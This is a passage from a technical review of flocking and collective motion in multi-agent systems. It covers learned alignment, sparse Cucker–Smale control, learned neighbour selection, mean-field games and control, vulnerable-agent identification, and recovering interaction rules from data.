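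The same limits explain why agents that began far apart or with very different headings split into separate groups. They planned only four steps ahead, which was too few for their plans to include a single flock. The assumption that others fly straight on also suits a flock that is already aligned. Charlesworth and Turner did get aligned flocks under other assumptions, including one in which each agent expected the others to follow a Vicsek-type rule. They also trained a neural network on 10 million of the calculated decisions, and it closely reproduced the flock's motion with far less computation.

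Agents that kept their options open thus formed one flock in Charlesworth and Turner's study but opposing streams in the study by Shah and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from what the agents were designed to vary. Charlesworth and Turner's agents had to stay near others to see them from many angles, and alignment helps with that. Those of Shah and colleagues needed control over their own heading, so they had to resist neighbours that pulled them back into line. They also had alignment built into their motion, which Charlesworth and Turner's agents did not. Because the two studies differ in both respects, it is unclear from them which difference matters more.

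Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, found that even the visual version does not always lead to alignment. He replaced the number of different views with their entropy, which also depends on how often each view occurs. Four equally frequent views have an entropy of 1.39, but if one occurs 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Agents that flew fast and turned moderately formed aligned flocks. Other combinations of speed and turning gave disordered or rotating groups.

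Alignment improved slightly when agents expected the others to make random turns of about 5° to 7° per step instead of flying straight. Turner argues that this expectation makes the agents' predictions more accurate because the others really do wobble by about that much. Alignment broke down only when the expected turns reached about 45°, but actual random turns destroyed it at about 12°.

### Comparing the designs

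The table compares the designs that differ most in what the researchers supplied. It leaves out the rewards for escaping predators and for reaching food on a track.

| Study | What agents could observe and do | What they sought | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durve and colleagues | observe a relative heading; turn | not losing neighbours | Vicsek's rule |
| Brambati and colleagues | observe distances; mix alignment and attraction | neighbours near, but not too near | a flock, or a swarm if crowding was free |
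| Muñoz-Gil and colleagues | see others and their success; fly on or turn at random | targets | clusters |
| Shah and colleagues | steer, on top of built-in alignment | control over their own heading | two opposing streams |
| Charlesworth and Turner | see others; change speed or turn | many different future views | a flock |

The 2019 experiments of Durve and colleagues are the clearest evidence that agents can learn to align when they are rewarded for something else. The agents could choose any of seven turns at each of 32 angles, which allows about 10^27 different rules, including rules for turning away from the average heading. Their tables started empty, so no rule had an initial advantage. Brambati and colleagues made alignment available from the start, so their result is better evidence of when agents use alignment than of how it could arise. The streams in Shah and colleagues' work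 suggest that self-interested agents may not align even when they can affect each other.

These simulations do not establish why real animals align, because they show that several quite different goals are each sufficient to produce alignment under certain conditions. Some of these goals lead to different predictions. If alignment serves as a memory for direction, as in the experiments of López-Incera and colleagues, animals should align more when food is far away. If it prevents collisions, animals that can safely bump into each other should be more likely to swarm rather than align.

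The most useful clue for robot designers may be that the agents in many of these experiments cannot stop. Agents that must keep moving at a nearly constant speed can stay together only by flying in parallel or by repeatedly turning back towards each other. Robots that can hover can also stay together by remaining still, and a motionless group can keep perfect spacing without aligning.

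## Can a learned controller choose which agents should interact?

A controller can help a group flock without changing how its agents align, either by pushing selected agents from outside or by deciding which agents influence each other. The agents don't need training, though the controller may. So far, there is better evidence for simple rules that choose which agents to push than for learned controllers that choose which agents should interact.

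### Pushing one agent at a time

Caponigro, Fornasier and colleagues (2012), in *Sparse Stabilization and Control of Alignment Models*, studied Cucker–Smale groups that would not flock unaided. With the communication weight ψ, this can happen only when the decay exponent β is above 1/2. They add a push u_i to each agent's acceleration:

dv_i/dt = (K/N) Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|)(v_j − v_i) + u_i

The controller's pushes may have a total strength of at most M at any moment. One solution is to push every agent towards the average velocity, in proportion to its deviation. This works from any initial state, however small M is, but the controller has to act on the whole group all the time. Caponigro and colleagues proved that the controller can instead act on one agent at a time, applying a push of strength M to the agent whose velocity is farthest from the average.

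The pushes change the velocity variance at the rate

(2/N) Σ_i u_i·(v_i − v̄)

so a push of a given strength lowers the variance most when it acts on the agent with the largest deviation. Suppose nine agents have velocity 0 and one has velocity 10. The average is 1, so the fast agent deviates by 9 and the others by 1 each. Spending the whole push on the fast agent lowers the variance five times as fast as dividing it equally among all ten.

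The farthest agent's deviation is at least the root-mean-square deviation, √Var, so √Var falls at a rate of at least M/N. With 100 agents, M = 1 and an initial √Var of 1, the controller brings √Var to zero in at most 100 time units, even if the agents' own alignment contributes nothing.

Usually the controller can stop earlier and leave the rest to alignment. Take two agents with β = 1 and K = 1 that start at the same point with a relative speed of 2. Unaided, they keep a relative speed of 0.43 forever. If the controller pushes one of them with a strength of 0.1, their relative speed is

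v(t) = 2 − arctan x(t) − 0.1t

where x is the gap between them. After 4.3 time units, the push has removed 0.43 of relative speed. Alignment can remove the other 1.57, so a slightly longer push is enough for the two to flock. The push also shifts their average velocity by about 0.2, since it comes from outside the group.

The controller of Caponigro and colleagues switches off once the positions and velocities meet a condition that guarantees flocking. For large groups, this condition is so strict that the controller has to do nearly all the aligning before it can switch off. The condition based on the largest distance and the largest velocity difference would often let it stop much earlier.

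If two agents deviate equally, the controller could switch between them infinitely often. Caponigro and colleagues therefore let it choose a new agent only at fixed intervals, and proved that this still works if the intervals are short enough.

This controller reacts only to the present state, while others plan a sequence of pushes in advance. *Sparse stabilization of mean-field agent dynamics through a three-operator splitting method* (2025) computes such a plan for 20 agents on a line over 15 time units, with a penalty on pushing that favours acting on few agents. The agents reached a common velocity, whereas without control they stayed dispersed. *Control to flocking of the kinetic Cucker-Smale model* (2014) extends control to infinitely many agents. A single agent has no effect on a group that large, so the controller has to act on a fraction of the agents.

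### Choosing neighbours instead

None of these controllers learns, and all of them add a force to the model. A controller can also use the model's existing alignment, by changing the interaction graph or how strongly agents align with their neighbors.

*Using lazy agents to improve the flocking efficiency of multiple UAVs* takes the second approach for simulated fixed-wing drones. The drones follow an extended Cucker–Smale model that also keeps them at a set distance from each other, and some of them, the "lazy" agents, respond only weakly. A search program first looked for the best level of laziness for each drone. Because this search may be too slow to run in flight, the study also proposes a simple rule based on a drone's position and heading relative to the centre of the flock.

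*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Neighbor Selection of a Cucker-Smale Flocking Algorithm* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to choose neighbours. According to Song and Park, whose study builds on this work, the learned choices brought the agents' velocities within a set tolerance of each other sooner. Kim and Jung's model also included bonding forces between agents.

Song and Park then tried the same approach on the basic model, without bonding forces. The controllers tended to choose few links, and in some preliminary runs the agents took longer to align. The bonding forces may explain the difference. When a link also pulls agents together or pushes them apart, it can increase their velocity differences, so cutting it may help. In the basic model, a link between two agents with different velocities always lowers the velocity variance at that moment, at least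 in continuous time.

### How many links does fast flocking need?

To study the connection between speed and links, Song and Park used a Cucker–Smale model with a sublinear response, in which velocities can become exactly equal in finite time. Each velocity component k follows

dv_i^k/dt = Σ_j A_ij ψ(|x_j − x_i|) sign(v_j^k − v_i^k) |v_j^k − v_i^k|^(p−1)

A_ij is 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, p = 1.5, so agents respond to the square root of a velocity difference. Song and Park write the decay exponent as 0.5, which is β = 0.25 in the notation used here. They do not divide the sum by the number of agents, so for 20 agents the coupling corresponds to K = 20.

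They derived a lower limit on the flocking time by asking how fast velocity differences can possibly shrink. As before, let V² be the sum of the agents' squared deviations from the average velocity. Pairing each term with its mirror image gives

d(V²)/dt = −Σ_i Σ_j A_ij ψ(|x_j − x_i|) Σ_k |v_j^k − v_i^k|^p

Four steps turn this into a limit that depends on the number of links, m:

1. The weight ψ is never more than 1, so replacing it with 1 can only overstate the speed.
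2. In d dimensions, the sum over the components is at most d^(1−p/2) |v_j − v_i|^p.
3. The double sum has 2m non-zero terms, because each link appears twice. For a given sum of squares, the sum of p-th powers is largest when all terms are equal. It is therefore at most (2m)^(1−p/2) times the sum of squares raised to the power p/2.
4. The sum of squared velocity differences over the links is at most 2N V², its value when every pair has a link.

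For two dimensions and p = 1.5, the result is

d(V²)/dt ≥ −(4m)^(1/4) (2N)^(3/4) V^(3/2)

Dividing by 4V^(3/2) turns the left side into the rate of change of √V. If the number of links stays constant, the flocking time T therefore satisfies

T ≥ 4√V(0) / [(4m)^(1/4) (2N)^(3/4)]

If the number changes, the integral of m^(1/4) over time takes the place of T m^(1/4).

Adding links lowers this limit slowly. The limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of m, so halving it takes 16 times as many links. For a typical start with 20 agents in Song and Park's experiments, V(0) is about 25. The limit is then 0.24 time units with all 190 possible links and 0.43 with 19, the fewest that can connect all 20 agents.

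Song and Park also give an upper limit for groups that stay connected, which is about 19 million time units for the same start. The theory therefore leaves open almost any value between a fraction of a time unit and 19 million. Ha and colleagues extended their own finite-time results to networks that switch over time, but did not study how a controller should choose the switches.

### A controller for 190 links

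Song and Park used PPO to train a controller built on a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every agent to every other. At each step, the controller observes the positions and velocities of all 20 agents and switches each of the 190 possible links on or off.

The agents start at random positions in a square of side 20, with speeds between 0 and 10 and random headings. Each step lasts 0.1 time units. An episode succeeds if the velocity variance falls below 0.1 before a deadline. Song and Park trained separate controllers with deadlines of 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 and 1,000 steps. They tested each controller on 5,000 starts with a limit of 100 steps.

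The reward at each step is 50 times the fall in variance. Success adds a bonus of 100, while missing the deadline gives −100 instead. Both are small compared with the total reward for reducing the variance. Speeds drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 have a mean square of 33.3, so the initial variance averages about 31.7. Reducing it to 0.1 earns about 1,580, nearly 16 times the success bonus.

Almost any controller that gets the agents close to alignment earns most of those 1,580 points, so the final ±100 can still decide which of two good controllers scores higher. With the discount factor of 0.99, delaying the whole fall in variance by ten steps lowers the score by about 150 points, so the controller with the 1,000-step deadline also scored higher if it reduced the variance sooner.

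Song and Park averaged the number of links over each episode, and the table's link columns give the lowest and highest of these averages. The last column gives the correlation, for successful episodes only, between an episode's average number of links and the number of steps it took.

| Training deadline (steps) | Training rounds | Success | Lowest average links | Highest average links | Correlation |
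|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 98.76% | 50.39 | 177.85 | −0.59 |
| 20 | 400 | 90.58% | 34.01 | 149.23 | −0.39 |
| 30 | 380 | 96.08% | 33.25 | 146.12 | −0.30 |
| 50 | 200 | 99.86% | 81.29 | 154.66 | −0.37 |
| 100 | 300 | 97.64% | 33.51 | 119.67 | −0.68 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 97.96% | 30.31 | 149.18 | −0.49 |

### Did time pressure make the controller add links?

Song and Park conclude that it did, but only below a threshold. The average number of links peaked at 177.85 with the 10-step deadline and at no more than 154.66 with the others. They write that the other peaks were between 141 and 155, but the peak with the 100-step deadline was 119.67.

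The controller trained with a 10-step deadline seems to use more links than the one trained with a 1,000-step deadline, even when both align the agents quickly. Among episodes that ended within about ten steps, the median was roughly 145 links for the first controller and 120 for the second. The medians are better evidence than the maximums, each of which depends on a single episode out of 5,000, or the minimums, which show no trend.

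The theorem does not explain this difference, because it does not require more than 19 links at any of the six deadlines. Ten steps are 1 time unit, more than twice the 0.43 that the theorem requires with only 19 links. Even if all 20 agents started at speed 10 with an average velocity of zero, the most extreme start possible, the required time with 19 links would be 0.57.

A rough estimate of how fast the agents actually align suggests another explanation. For random positions in the square, ψ averages about 0.35. Suppose half the agents differ from the other half by s in each velocity component. With all links on, each agent responds to ten agents in the other half, and the two halves approach each other by

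0.1 × 20 × 0.35 × √s = 0.7√s

per step, which lowers √s by about 0.35. A typical start corresponds to s ≈ 8 and success to s ≈ 0.45, so alignment should take about six steps. Song and Park found a mean of 6.5 with all links on.

In this estimate, halving the number of links doubles the time. An untrained network that switched each link on with probability 1/2 would use about 95 links and need about 13 steps. That misses the 10-step deadline but meets all the others, so only the shortest deadline would give the controller a strong reason to learn to use more links. Time pressure would still be the cause, as Song and Park argue, but the threshold would come from the starting point of training, not from their theorem. Running a controller that switches links at random would test this, but their only baseline is the complete graph.

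The correlations are consistent with more links saving time, but they are weak evidence for it. A controller may use many links while velocities differ widely and fewer as they converge. Longer episodes would then average fewer links because they include more of the late steps. Measuring the effect of the links themselves would require runs that start from the same positions and velocities but use different, fixed numbers of links.

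Differences in training also make the controllers harder to compare. Training ran for 200 to 400 rounds, and Song and Park gave some of the short deadlines more rounds because early failures slowed learning. They report one controller per deadline, so some of the differences in results may be chance variation between training runs. Success does not vary regularly with the deadline. The controller trained with a 20-step deadline failed on 471 of the 5,000 starts, and the one trained with a 50-step deadline failed on seven.

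### Why did it leave links off?

Switching on every link at every step would have worked better than using a learned controller. With this complete graph, the agents reached the target in 4 to 9 steps, within even the shortest deadline. Many episodes with learned graphs took between 10 and 50 steps, and every learned controller failed from some starting conditions.

Song and Park suggest that the controllers learned to use just enough links to succeed, but incomplete learning seems more likely. The reward did not penalise links, so using fewer brought no benefit, while slower alignment reduced the total reward through discounting. Each link contributes on average about half a percent of the fall in variance, and the controller has to learn from that small effect while also trying out changes to the other 189.

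Leaving links off could also help if the agents overshoot. In the example with two halves, a step of 0.1 overshoots once s is below about 0.49, and below about 0.12 the difference grows again. With all links on, the two halves would eventually alternate between differences of about +0.12 and −0.12. The variance would then be below 0.01, far under the success threshold of 0.1, so overshoot is unlikely to explain the missing links here. In a much denser group, where all agents are within about 1 unit of each other, overshoot could keep the variance above 0.1, and switching some links off would help.

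### One controller, not twenty learners

In Song and Park's study, a single controller sees all 20 agents and sets every link between them, while the agents follow a fixed rule. Only the controller learns, so the study avoids the multi-agent learning problem of other learners whose behaviour keeps changing. However, the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 190 for 20 agents to 4,950 for 100.

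In a drone swarm without a central controller, each drone would have to choose its own links from what it can observe. One drone might then respond to another that did not respond to it. Song and Park's derivation relies on two-way links, so it would not cover this case.

### Putting a price on links

Song and Park propose adding a cost for links in future work. Communication in real networks has a cost. *Topology Design for Distributed Consensus with Relay-Assisted Communication* (2026) adds relay links to networks whose members reach agreement by exchanging information with neighbours, so that they agree faster. Each further link typically helps less than the last, while the cost rises with the number of active links. The design therefore switches between several sets of relay links over time, using each with a certain probability, instead of keeping one set on permanently.

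For Song and Park's agents, a fixed penalty per link and step might not favour sparse graphs. By the estimate above, the agents need about 6.5 steps with all 190 links and about 13 with 95 random links, or 1,235 link-steps in both cases. A controller could reduce the total penalty only by choosing links that work better than random ones.

Some links are much more useful than others. With the square-root response, a link lowers V² at a rate proportional to ψ times the velocity difference to the power 1.5. At the same distance, a link between agents whose velocities differ by 4 in one component therefore lowers V² eight times as fast as a link between agents that differ by 1. A simple program could calculate this rate for all 190 links at each step and switch on only the 20 or 50 with the highest rates, much as Caponigro and colleagues' controller picks the agent with the largest deviation.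 A learned controller would have to beat that program with the same number of links to show that it had learned which agents should interact.

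## What happens when very many agents learn at once?

Joint learning soon becomes intractable as a group grows, because the number of possible group states rises exponentially with the number of agents. Mean-field methods avoid this by replacing the crowd with a distribution that gives the share of agents in each state. Each agent then learns against this distribution instead of against every other agent. One version of the resulting flocking problem has an exact solution, and researchers have developed learning methods for the others.

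### From a crowd to a distribution

Suppose 100 agents each have one of ten headings. The group can then be in 10^100 states, far too many to learn a separate response to each. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents at each heading matters, which leaves about 4 × 10^12 states. With infinitely many agents, the whole group can be described by ten fractions that add up to 1, each giving the share of agents at one heading.

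The original problem is even harder when each agent sees only part of the situation. According to *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior*, finding the best joint policy in that case has doubly exponential complexity in general. Thousands of simulated agents can train within minutes if they share one policy, but the policy they learn may not be a good one.

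The limit simplifies the problem because a single agent, which makes up only 1/N of the crowd, no longer affects the crowd's behavior. The random influences on different agents also average out, so the distribution changes predictably even though each agent's path remains random. When there are finitely many states and actions, the error of this approximation shrinks as 1/√N, so a group 100 times as large has a tenth of the error.

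The approximation can fail if behaviour changes abruptly with the distribution. Suppose half the agents fly east and half west, and all follow one rule if more than half fly east and another if fewer do. Chance will push a finite group above or below half, whereas the infinite group stays at exactly half.

### Individual costs and shared costs

In a mean-field game, each agent minimises its own cost and takes the distribution of agents as given. The solution is an equilibrium, which consists of a policy and the distribution that results when every agent uses it. At equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own policy.

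In mean-field control, all agents minimise a shared cost. A change of policy applies to every agent, so the calculation includes its effect on the distribution of agents. Suppose a whole flock flies west but would be better off flying east. An agent that turned alone would no longer be aligned with the rest, so flying west can be an equilibrium of the mean-field game, whereas mean-field control would turn the whole flock east.

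### The flocking game

In 2011, Mojtaba Nourian, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé turned the Cucker–Smale model into a mean-field game. Agents no longer have to follow the alignment rule. Each chooses its own acceleration u_i, while noise disturbs its velocity:

dx_i = v_i dt

dv_i = u_i dt + s dW_i

Here s is the strength of the noise, and each agent has its own Brownian motion W_i. Höfer and Soner (2025), in *Optimal Control and Potential Games in the Mean Field*, give the cost for a distribution. For N agents, it means that each agent minimises the long-run average of

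½|u_i|² + (κ/2) |(1/N) Σ_j ψ(|x_j − x_i|)(v_j − v_i)|²

The first term penalizes acceleration. The second penalizes a velocity mismatch with the crowd, giving nearby agents more weight, and κ sets the size of this penalty. Apart from the factor K, the expression between the second pair of bars is the acceleration given by the Cucker–Smale rule. The velocity differences are averaged before they are squared, so opposite differences cancel. For example, an agent at velocity 0, midway between two equal groups at −1 and 1, has no mismatch penalty.

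When β = 0, every weight is 1 and the mismatch is simply the agent's deviation from the average velocity, w = v_i − v̄. The problem is then linear-quadratic, meaning that the equations of motion are linear and the cost is quadratic. The best policy for such a problem is linear, so one only has to find the best K in u = −Kw. Under this policy, the variance of w in each direction settles at s²/(2K), which gives an average cost of

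(K²/2 + κ/2) · s²/(2K) = (s²/4)(K + κ/K)

This is lowest at K = √κ. The equilibrium policy is therefore

u_i = −√κ (v_i − v̄)

which is exactly the Cucker–Smale rule for β = 0 with coupling √κ. For κ = 1 the variance is s²/2, in agreement with the theorem by Nourian and colleagues that Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way*, cite. The average velocity can have any value, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

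Höfer and Soner solve the same kind of problem for agents that discount the future at a rate ρ. In the notation used here, the coupling becomes (√(4κ + ρ²) − ρ)/2. With κ = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowers the coupling from 1 to 0.62, because the penalty for accelerating is immediate but the benefit of better alignment comes later.

In the infinite group, v̄ never changes, so agents can know it in advance. They can then follow the equilibrium policy by observing only their own velocity, although finding the equilibrium requires knowledge of the whole crowd.

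For β above 0, the weights depend on distance and the cost is no longer quadratic. The average velocity is also no longer enough to describe the crowd, because an agent's cost depends on which velocities occur where. One has to solve two equations together, because each depends on the other's solution. The first runs backwards in time and gives the future cost from each state, and the second runs forwards and gives the distribution of agents over states. In three dimensions, a state consists of six numbers, so a grid with 50 values for each has about 16 billion cells.

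Nourian and colleagues therefore studied small β as a slight change to the solvable case. They also proved that, for β above 0, if the mean-field problem has a unique solution, that solution is nearly an equilibrium for a large finite group. The usual condition for uniqueness does not help here, because it typically requires agents to avoid crowds, while the flocking cost encourages them to gather.

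In open space, the game can have an equilibrium without a flock. If no agent steers, noise makes velocity differences grow as √t and distances as t^(3/2). The weight between a typical pair of agents then falls as t^(−3β), which is faster than velocity differences grow if β is above 1/6. In that case, every agent's long-run average cost is zero, the lowest possible, although the group has scattered.

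### When does self-interest serve the group?

At β = 0, the equilibrium is also the shared optimum. When an agent changes its velocity, it shifts the average slightly, which leaves some agents closer to the average and others farther from it. Deviations from the average add up to zero, so these effects on the total cost cancel, and an agent can ignore its influence on others without harming the group.

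Other costs do not have this property, but Höfer and Soner show how to construct a game from a given shared cost. Each agent's individual cost is the rate at which the shared cost would rise if there were slightly more agents in its state. They prove that any policy that minimises the shared cost is an equilibrium of this game, which they call a potential game. The individual cost is the many-agent counterpart of a difference reward, which compares the group's reward with and without one agent.

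For flocking, take a shared cost per agent of ½|u|² plus κ/4 times the average of ψ|v_j − v_i|² over all pairs. In the matching game, an agent pays κ/2 times the average of ψ|v_j − v_i|² over all others, twice its own share. The factor is 2 because a velocity difference between two agents costs both of them. If agents paid only their own share, then at β = 0 they would align with coupling √(κ/2) instead of √κ, and the velocity variance would be 41% above the optimum. (In their flocking example, Höfer and Soner print the gradient of this cost instead of the cost itself, which conflicts with their general formula and is probably a slip.)

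This potential game differs slightly from the 2011 game of Nourian and colleagues because it squares velocity differences before averaging them. It therefore penalizes an agent midway between two opposing groups for its mismatch with both. Because of this difference, the theorem does not show that the equilibrium of the 2011 game is best for the group when β is above 0.

The theorem also holds in only one direction, since an equilibrium of the potential game need not minimise the shared cost. Höfer and Soner's other example, a game based on the Kuramoto model of synchronising oscillators, illustrates this. If the oscillators' phases are treated as headings, each agent's cost is a penalty for turning plus κ times the average of 1 − cos(θ_j − θ_i) over the others. When headings are spread evenly over all directions, this average is 1 whichever way an agent faces, so no agent gains by turning.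 This disordered state is an equilibrium even if κ is so large that every agent would have a lower cost in an aligned group. A learning method may therefore find an equilibrium that does not minimise the shared cost.

### Learning an equilibrium

Perrin and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to find equilibria for β above 0. Their method is a form of fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of the crowd's past behaviour. Each round has three steps:

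1. Train a policy against a fixed crowd, drawn from the average of all earlier distributions.
2. Simulate agents that follow this policy, and train a neural network to generate positions and velocities like theirs.
3. Add this distribution to the average, in which every round counts equally.

If agents responded only to the crowd's latest distribution, they could cycle, like two learners that keep swapping headings. Averaging the distributions dampens these swings, because the tenth distribution makes up only a tenth of the average.

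The agents moved in a periodic box with sides of 200, and each velocity component stayed between −1 and 1. The main test was two-dimensional, and its reward favoured alignment, speed and closeness to either of two parallel lines 100 units apart, while penalising acceleration. With β = 0, all agents moved in the same direction, whether they gathered on one line or both. With β = 100, the agents on one line moved left and those on the other moved right.

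The second result may be weak evidence about alignment. At β = 100, the weight is 0.37 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.2, so agents hardly influence each other beyond that. If they were spread evenly along the two lines in strips 1 unit wide, the alignment term would be less than a ten-millionth of the reward for full speed. Agents would have to bunch together very tightly for the alignment reward to matter. All agents also share a policy based on their own position and velocity, which can send everyone on the upper line left and everyone on the lower line right even if they ignore each other.

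In a simpler test with β = 0 and no noise, the reward for speed, which kept agents from standing still, made four diagonal directions equally good. The method settled on one of the four at random when the starting velocities were unbiased, but a bias in those velocities determined the direction. Perrin and colleagues also trained agents to fly between columns in three dimensions, and different training runs led to different routes.

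No exact solution was available for comparison, so they estimated *exploitability*, which is how much one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while all the others keep theirs. It is zero at an equilibrium. Because the best policy was unknown, they used the newest learned policy in its place and compared its reward with the average reward of earlier policies against the same crowd. The estimate fell during training. However, it can be too low if the learning algorithm misses a better policy, and its size depends on the scale of the reward, so the fall is better evidence of progress than of having reached an equilibrium.

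### Three updates at once

Fictitious play trains a new policy in every round. In *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow*, Zhou, Zhou and Hu (2025) instead improve the policy (the actor), an estimate of future costs (the critic), and the distribution together in small steps.

To update the distribution, the program draws one set of agents from the current estimate and simulates another under the current policy. It pairs agents across the two sets to minimize the total squared distance between partners, then moves each agent in the first set part of the way towards its partner. For example, if every agent has velocity 1 in the estimate and 3 in the simulation, moving a quarter of the way gives every agent velocity 1.5. Averaging the distributions with the same weights, as in fictitious play, would leave three quarters of the agents at 1 and put one quarter at 3.

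Zhou and colleagues prove that the combined error shrinks exponentially if, among other conditions, the three step sizes are in suitable proportions. Their proof also requires noise in every component of an agent's state. In the flocking game, noise acts on velocities but not directly on positions, so the theorem does not cover this game.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a three-dimensional Cucker–Smale game with β = 0.2, lasting 1 time unit. Initial positions and velocities were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Training took three hours on one graphics processor. The game has no exact solution, so they compared their result with an earlier numerical solution by Jiequn Han, Ruimeng Hu and Jihao Long. They plotted one component of position and one of velocity at five moments and judged the agreement as good as in their other tests, but gave no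 error figure for this comparison.

One of those other tests, a model of lending between banks, has an exact solution. The method's total cost was within 0.05% of the exact value, and its control decisions had a relative error of about 2.5%. This makes the flocking result more credible, but the banking model is linear-quadratic and only one-dimensional.

The flocking test was also too short for a flock to settle. With the same costs and β = 0, the exact policy would reduce each agent's deviation from the average velocity by only about 54% in 1 time unit, even without noise. The comparison tests whether the method solves the game accurately, but not how well agents align in the long run.

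### Learning a shared rule

*Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* applies mean-field control to a Vicsek task with 200 agents. Each agent observes only the relative headings of its neighbours, and all agents share one reward. During training, a central controller observes the distribution of all agents and chooses one rule, which every agent applies to its own observations in the next step. The controller is the only learner, so PPO can train it like a single agent.

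The agents do not need the controller once training is over, because the distribution of an infinite group develops predictably from a known start. One can therefore work out the sequence of rules in advance and give it to every agent. However, the controller must not choose at random. If it chose randomly between "all fly east" and "all fly west", the group would stay together during training but split in two later, when each agent made its own random choice.

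Polar order Φ came close to 0.99 in a periodic square and exceeded 0.9 on three surfaces whose edges are joined with a twist, such as the Möbius strip. Agents in the periodic square showed no preferred direction across training runs. On the twisted surfaces, they tended to avoid directions in which crossing an edge would flip their heading.

The researchers also reversed the goal and rewarded misalignment. Φ fell to around 0.01, below the 0.07 typical of 200 random headings. The agents therefore seem to have balanced their headings against each other, since ignoring their neighbours would have left Φ near 0.07.

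The best possible result was unknown here too, so the researchers compared their mean-field method with two standard multi-agent versions of PPO. With 200 agents, its results were usually about as good as theirs, so it had no clear advantage in quality. But it could be much faster. In another task, where 50 agents had to gather in one place, a training step took about 6 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for agents that learned independently.

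The researchers also tested the theory behind the method. Performance quickly leveled off as they added agents, and a policy trained with 200 agents also worked with as few as 25. Agents that followed a precomputed sequence of rules aligned almost as well as agents guided by a controller that observed the distribution. They could even align by using the first rule at every step. But when they started close together and fairly well aligned, that rule initially made them less aligned, probably because training had prepared it for a more scattered start.

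Another test suggests that observing the distribution helps the controller learn. A controller trained without this information failed to find a useful rule, although a single fixed rule would have been enough.

### What the limit leaves out

Small groups are less predictable than their mean-field limit. When N agents steer towards their current average velocity in the flocking game with β = 0, noise makes that average drift by about s√(t/N) in each direction over time t. With 100 agents and s = 0.1, that is 1 unit after 10,000 time units. An infinite group would not drift. Agents in a small group can prevent the drift by steering towards a precomputed average, but they then rely on a shared reference instead of on each other.

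Some disturbances do not average out even in an infinite group. For example, a gust of wind that hits every agent changes the whole distribution of agents at random, and a sequence of rules computed in advance cannot respond to it. Höfer and Soner's theorem allows for such common noise, but the theory behind the Vicsek task does not.

A Vicsek flock also does not necessarily approach the mean-field limit as it grows. The limit assumes a fixed area, so each agent gains neighbours as the flock grows. Physicists usually enlarge the area with the flock to keep the density constant. At a density of 2 and an interaction radius of 1, an agent has about six neighbours whether the flock has 1,000 members or a billion, so the neighbours' random errors never cancel completely.

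Bands depend on dense regions tolerating more noise than sparse ones. If every agent had infinitely many neighbours, errors would cancel equally well in both, so this reason for bands would disappear. Bands would still be possible in principle, because the distribution of agents can be uneven in space.

Clusters cause a related problem, because agents that gather in one place see similar neighbours and may align only with each other. The researchers behind the Vicsek task suggest this as one possible reason why their method did worse when agents could turn but not move, although they did not observe such clusters there. Another explanation they give is that movement makes alignment easier, as it does in Toner and Tu's theory.

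### Which agents matter most?

In practice, agents have different positions and neighbours, so the effect of failures can depend on which agents fail as well as how many. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for the agents whose failure would harm a large group most in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Li and colleagues let an attacker choose a fixed number of agents at the start and train a harmful policy for them, while the others keep their original policy. In a milder version, a chosen agent follows the harmful policy only part of the time. There are about 6 × 10^139 ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000, so training an attacker for each set is impossible. They prove that the choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

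The method estimates the damage from records of normal operation, so the attacker trains the harmful policy only after selecting the agents. It calculates how low the group's future reward could fall if the chosen agents' actions changed by a limited amount. It then selects agents one at a time, either by always adding the one with the largest estimated effect or by using reinforcement learning to plan the whole sequence. Choosing 100 of 1,000 agents the first way requires about 95,000 comparisons.

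The tests included both learned policies and systems with fixed rules. In 17 of 18 tasks, the agents the method selected caused more harm than those the comparison methods chose. Earlier approaches had chosen agents at random, by their features or with an evolutionary search, but only in small groups.

Selecting agents to fail one at a time, always taking the most harmful next one, can miss the worst combination. Suppose two agents each connect the same two parts of a flock. If only one fails, the other keeps the parts in contact, so neither looks important by itself. If both fail, the flock may split. Reinforcement learning could in principle find such a pair, because it can select the first agent for the harm that becomes possible when the second is selected too.

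## Can the rule or reward be recovered from watching a flock?

Researchers who film a flock of birds see how the birds move, but not what rule they follow or what they gain by it. They can try to recover the interaction rule from the recorded positions and velocities, or use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best policy. The Vicsek and Cucker–Smale models are convenient tests for such methods because whoever runs the simulation knows the rule and can compare it with the estimate. A recovered reward is harder to check because the agents in these models follow a rule and have no reward.

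### Recovering the communication weight

Suppose two Cucker–Smale agents are 3 units apart, with velocities 1 and 3 and K = 1. The slower one accelerates at (1/2)ψ(3)(3 − 1) = ψ(3). An observer who measures an acceleration of 0.56 therefore knows that ψ(3) = 0.56, which is its value when β = 0.25. In a larger group, each acceleration combines influences from many distances, so separating them takes many measurements.

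Maggioni, Miller and Zhong (2020), in *Data-driven Discovery of Emergent Behaviors in Collective Dynamics*, estimated the rule followed by 20 simulated agents with β = 0.25. They assumed that the agents follow the Cucker–Smale equation with an unknown weight ψ, which here includes the factor K. They built ψ from 100 simple functions, each covering a short range of distances. They then scaled each function to minimize the total squared difference between predicted and observed accelerations. This only requires solving 100 linear equations.

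Assuming the form of the equation makes the problem much easier. Twenty agents in a plane have 80 position and velocity coordinates, and learning a rule that could depend on them in any way would take far more data than learning a function of one distance.

The data came from 500 runs of 5 time units each, with agents starting at random positions in a square of side 10. The estimated weight had a relative error of 0.47%. When the estimated model was run from new starting states, its typical error was about 0.2% for positions and about 0.3% for velocities, even up to time 50.

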